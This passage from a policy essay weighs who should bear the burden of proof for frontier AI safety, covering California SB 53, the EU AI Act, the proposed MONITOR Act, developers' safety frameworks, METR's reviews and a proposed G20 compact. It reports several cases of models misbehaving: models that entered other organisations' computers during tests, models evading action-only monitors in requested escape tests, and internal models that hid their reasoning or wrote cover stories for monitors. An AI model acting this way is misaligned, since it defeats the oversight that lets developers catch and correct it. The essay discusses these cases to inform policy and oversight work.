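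SB 53 also defines danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer has to report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The models that entered other organisations' computers in 2026 injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in its four cases. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to report those cases to California, but it disclosed them anyway.

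The EU AI Act gives officials more power, mostly after release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can run its own evaluations, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn.

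American drug law has shifted the burden of proof fully to manufacturers. After a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to show that a drug is both safe and effective and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would similarly require government approval before an advanced AI model's release. Congress has not passed it or either of the other two major federal proposals that Transformer compared in December 2026.

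| Rule | What the developer must do before release | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish its own risk assessment | Fine it for misleading statements or breaking its framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same, with a dedicated oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The same | The same, with yearly outside audits |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | Evaluate a model, fine its developer, have the model withdrawn |
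| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Obtain approval | Refuse approval |
| American drug law | Prove safety and effectiveness | Refuse approval |

Approval would be harder to run for AI than for drugs. The FDA judges a medicine for a specific use in specific patients, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, and the intrusions of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. An approval system that followed Shrader-Frechette's reasoning would therefore have to cover the first serious use inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries of those risks, but they don't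 need permission to start using a model internally.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic's first, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous capability with safeguards and committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for those safeguards. Anthropic had in effect voluntarily accepted the burden of proof, because it would have to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. But it also judged whether it had shown this, and it could rewrite the policy.

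In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, it might let less careful ones take the lead. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the public will learn of a weakened commitment, but nobody can forbid it.

A dispute over another threshold shows how much depends on who judges it. Anthropic's policy treats it as a warning sign if AI dramatically speeds up AI research, since faster progress leaves less time to find dangers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below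 a factor of 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher.

METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, although it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

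The August public statement left out a doubt that readers needed to know about, though it wasn't false, since the central estimate was below 2. Nobody can measure such a factor accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Under Shrader-Frechette's rule, a doubt of that size counts against whoever wants to impose the risk, so the company should have treated the threshold as crossed, although its own policy allowed it to wait. METR could point this out only because Anthropic had let it see the private report.

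On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers across the industry agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This comes closer to Shrader-Frechette's rule than anything now in American law, because a developer that couldn't show this would have to wait.

The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error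 from rewards. Perplexity also wouldn't measure whether the safeguards work. Somebody would have to judge that separately, and if the judges were other developers, their interest in releasing their own next models could bias them.

### Inability, good behaviour and oversight

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main ways a developer can argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause one, that there is good reason to trust the model's behaviour, or that the developer's controls are strong enough to stop the model if it tries. At the end of 2026, all three arguments were weaker than the developers' reports alone would suggest.

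Inability is the easiest safety argument to test and used to be the most convincing, since a model that can't write working attack code can't carry out a cyberattack. But the tests have to keep up with the models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

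Faster progress also shortens the time for which the argument from inability holds. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, a test that would once have reassured people for a year may now do so for only six months.

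Readers can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, including measurements from its training process, test scores for internal models and interviews with staff, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR disclosed how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence and said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could make everyone less safe. But it justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, not from every official, since drug companies show the FDA trade secrets that their rivals never see.

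METR's earlier reviews give some idea of what such a judge might find. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its size and wording. Six months later, a much deeper review found more cause for worry about speed, though METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low. That agreement from an outside body with private access is the best evidence any developer has offered, but it covers only one company, one kind of danger and models that have since been overtaken.

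The case for trusting the models' behaviour is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute tests many frontier models before release, and its researchers do not think developers can guarantee that the models will behave as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, remains unsolved. They cite recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

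For oversight, developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both, so that it can block dangerous steps. Taylor and colleagues call a model monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the institute's summary of the work, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to attempt simulated escapes from weak test environments, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

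The testers had asked for the escapes, so these results do not show that models are hiding plans from their developers. They matter because a developer that can't guarantee its models will behave well has to rely more on catching misbehaviour. Outsiders have also found gaps in developers' internal monitoring. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems in early 2026, and in the autumn METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. It counts in the companies' favour that they invited these attacks, which gave them the chance to fix what the testers found.

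Mills's (2026) Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and a few had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for their monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

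Anonymous sources are hard to assess, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. But many employees own shares in their companies and would lose money if releases stopped, so their doubts go against their interests. Some of what they describe also fits the British findings. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

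The delay is evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before speed. A promise that it may do so again does not prove that its next model is safe, and under Shrader-Frechette's rule the employees don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

### One in a million

Shrader-Frechette cites a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as the usual regulatory norm, and most estimates of the danger from AI are far higher. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power within the next hundred years. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 500 times the norm.

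Other groups gave lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3 percent, about 390 times the regulators' level. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent, about 50 times that level. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the chance of AI destroying humanity below 0.01 percent, which would just meet the norm if his estimate covered a century. At the other extreme, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers extinction very likely if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions.

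These multiples should not be read as measurements, because the surveys record opinions about something that has never happened. A regulator who calculates a one-in-a-million risk for a solvent, by contrast, extrapolates to people from tumours in animals. The survey answers also change with the wording. A slightly different question in the 2023 survey, about people losing control of AI, had a median answer of 10 percent. Shrader-Frechette proposed giving more weight to experts whose past estimates had proved accurate, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters have the best general record, although they underestimated how fast AI would advance.

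The norm applies to a single source of risk, such as one chemical, while the surveys cover everything that all AI developers might do in a century. A fair comparison would use the risk that a single model adds, which no survey measures. But extinction would be worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. If each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, about 8,000 deaths a year are expected, whether the deaths would be separate or everyone would die at once. Only the shared risk could end humanity, so the usual norm may be too lenient for it.

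People accept some risks well above one in a million. Road accidents kill roughly 120 in every million Americans each year, and few people want to ban cars. The one-in-a-million norm is closer to the level at which regulators start to pay attention. Used that way, it is helpful even when the estimates are poor. All but the most optimistic of these estimates are far enough above it that developers should have to justify themselves. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the benefits and on who accepts it, and a survey can't settle that.

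The burden of proof is on developers, so it doesn't help them that their critics haven't proved a 5 percent risk either. Estimates range from below 0.01 percent to near certainty, as one would expect when the evidence is inadequate. Shrader-Frechette would give the benefit of that doubt to the people exposed to the risk. She would also have to say what evidence could remove the doubt, since a developer cannot show from experience that its models won't cause a disaster that has never occurred. The most a developer can reasonably owe is evidence about the steps that would lead to one, such as whether its monitors catch a model that tries to escape.

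### The developer that stops

A developer may say that if it stops to prove its case, a less careful rival will overtake it. Firms that exported hazards to poor countries made a similar argument, and Shrader-Frechette partly agreed, since she does not expect a single firm to make a heroic sacrifice. More of the duty therefore falls on governments, which can bind all competitors at once, and on citizens, who can press governments to do so.

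She is right that a state owes protection to citizens who pay taxes and obey its laws, in a way that a company doesn't, but her other reasons for preferring governments are weaker. She says that if companies had the main responsibility, governments would be powerless to correct them. That doesn't follow, since a driver's duty not to hit pedestrians doesn't reduce the power of the police. She also argues that industry's opposition to regulation shows it can't police itself, because if it could, it would have nothing to lose from regulation. But a firm may oppose a rule simply because it is expensive or badly written, and AI developers now ask for some rules themselves.

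Her rule that nobody may impose an incompensable harm without consent has no exception for firms that would otherwise go bankrupt, so excusing them is also hard to reconcile with that rule. Perhaps she would say that competition reduces a firm's blame but does not make its conduct permissible, which seems the better reading. A haulier who would lose every contract unless his drivers skipped sleep deserves some sympathy, but he still has no right to put exhausted drivers on the road.

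Anthropic says it dropped its commitment to pause because stopping alone could leave the public in more danger, since the remaining developers are less careful. This differs from the plea of bankruptcy. If it is true, it is a good reason, and Shrader-Frechette could accept it, since she lets other people's safety outweigh consent. But whether it is true depends on how rivals would respond. If one developer's withdrawal lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100,000, it would avoid 80,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. At the value American agencies place on a life, that is worth $800 billion, enough to justify closing a very large company.

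If the withdrawal raised the danger by the same small amount, closing the company would be equally wrong. The argument depends on whether withdrawal would slightly lower or slightly raise the danger, which nobody can measure. Every leading developer can also claim that the others are worse, and they can't all be right. Developers bear the burden of proof for this claim too, and a company that profits from continuing is a poor judge of it.

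Developers can do much of what they owe without giving rivals an advantage. They can isolate test environments, show unredacted evidence to officials who keep it secret, and publish their doubts about a threshold alongside their conclusion. Competition is a much better excuse for refusing a long pause than for publishing a misleadingly confident summary.

### A compact between governments

If the duty passes to governments, they face the same difficulty. Shrader-Frechette cites the lawyer Richard Stewart's point that American states can't adopt stricter environmental rules than their neighbours without losing business, which is why he favours federal regulation. For frontier AI, the equivalent of federal regulation would be an agreement that included at least the United States and China.

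On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible forum because both the United States and China belong to it. Disclosure would answer part of the complaint about redactions if governments can see what companies hide from each other. Whether the compact would move the burden of proof depends on the independent checks. If a checker can only publish its findings, developers will be in roughly the same position as they are under METR's reviews. If it can hold up a model until the developer answers its objections, no company will fall behind its competitors by waiting.

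The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, shows that this can work. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had resisted national limits because foreign rivals would ignore them, but it supported international ones. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so they gained little by doing so. But the chemicals had substitutes, and officials could measure the chemicals in tonnes. Governments can also measure computing power, and California and the EU already use it to decide which models their rules cover, but developers disagree about whether any single number captures how dangerous a model is.

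Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. Developers make the same argument about individual companies. It has some force against a pause, which Britain could not impose on American or Chinese firms, but much less against a duty to produce evidence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, so Parliament could require the company to show the institute its unredacted evidence without waiting for the G20.
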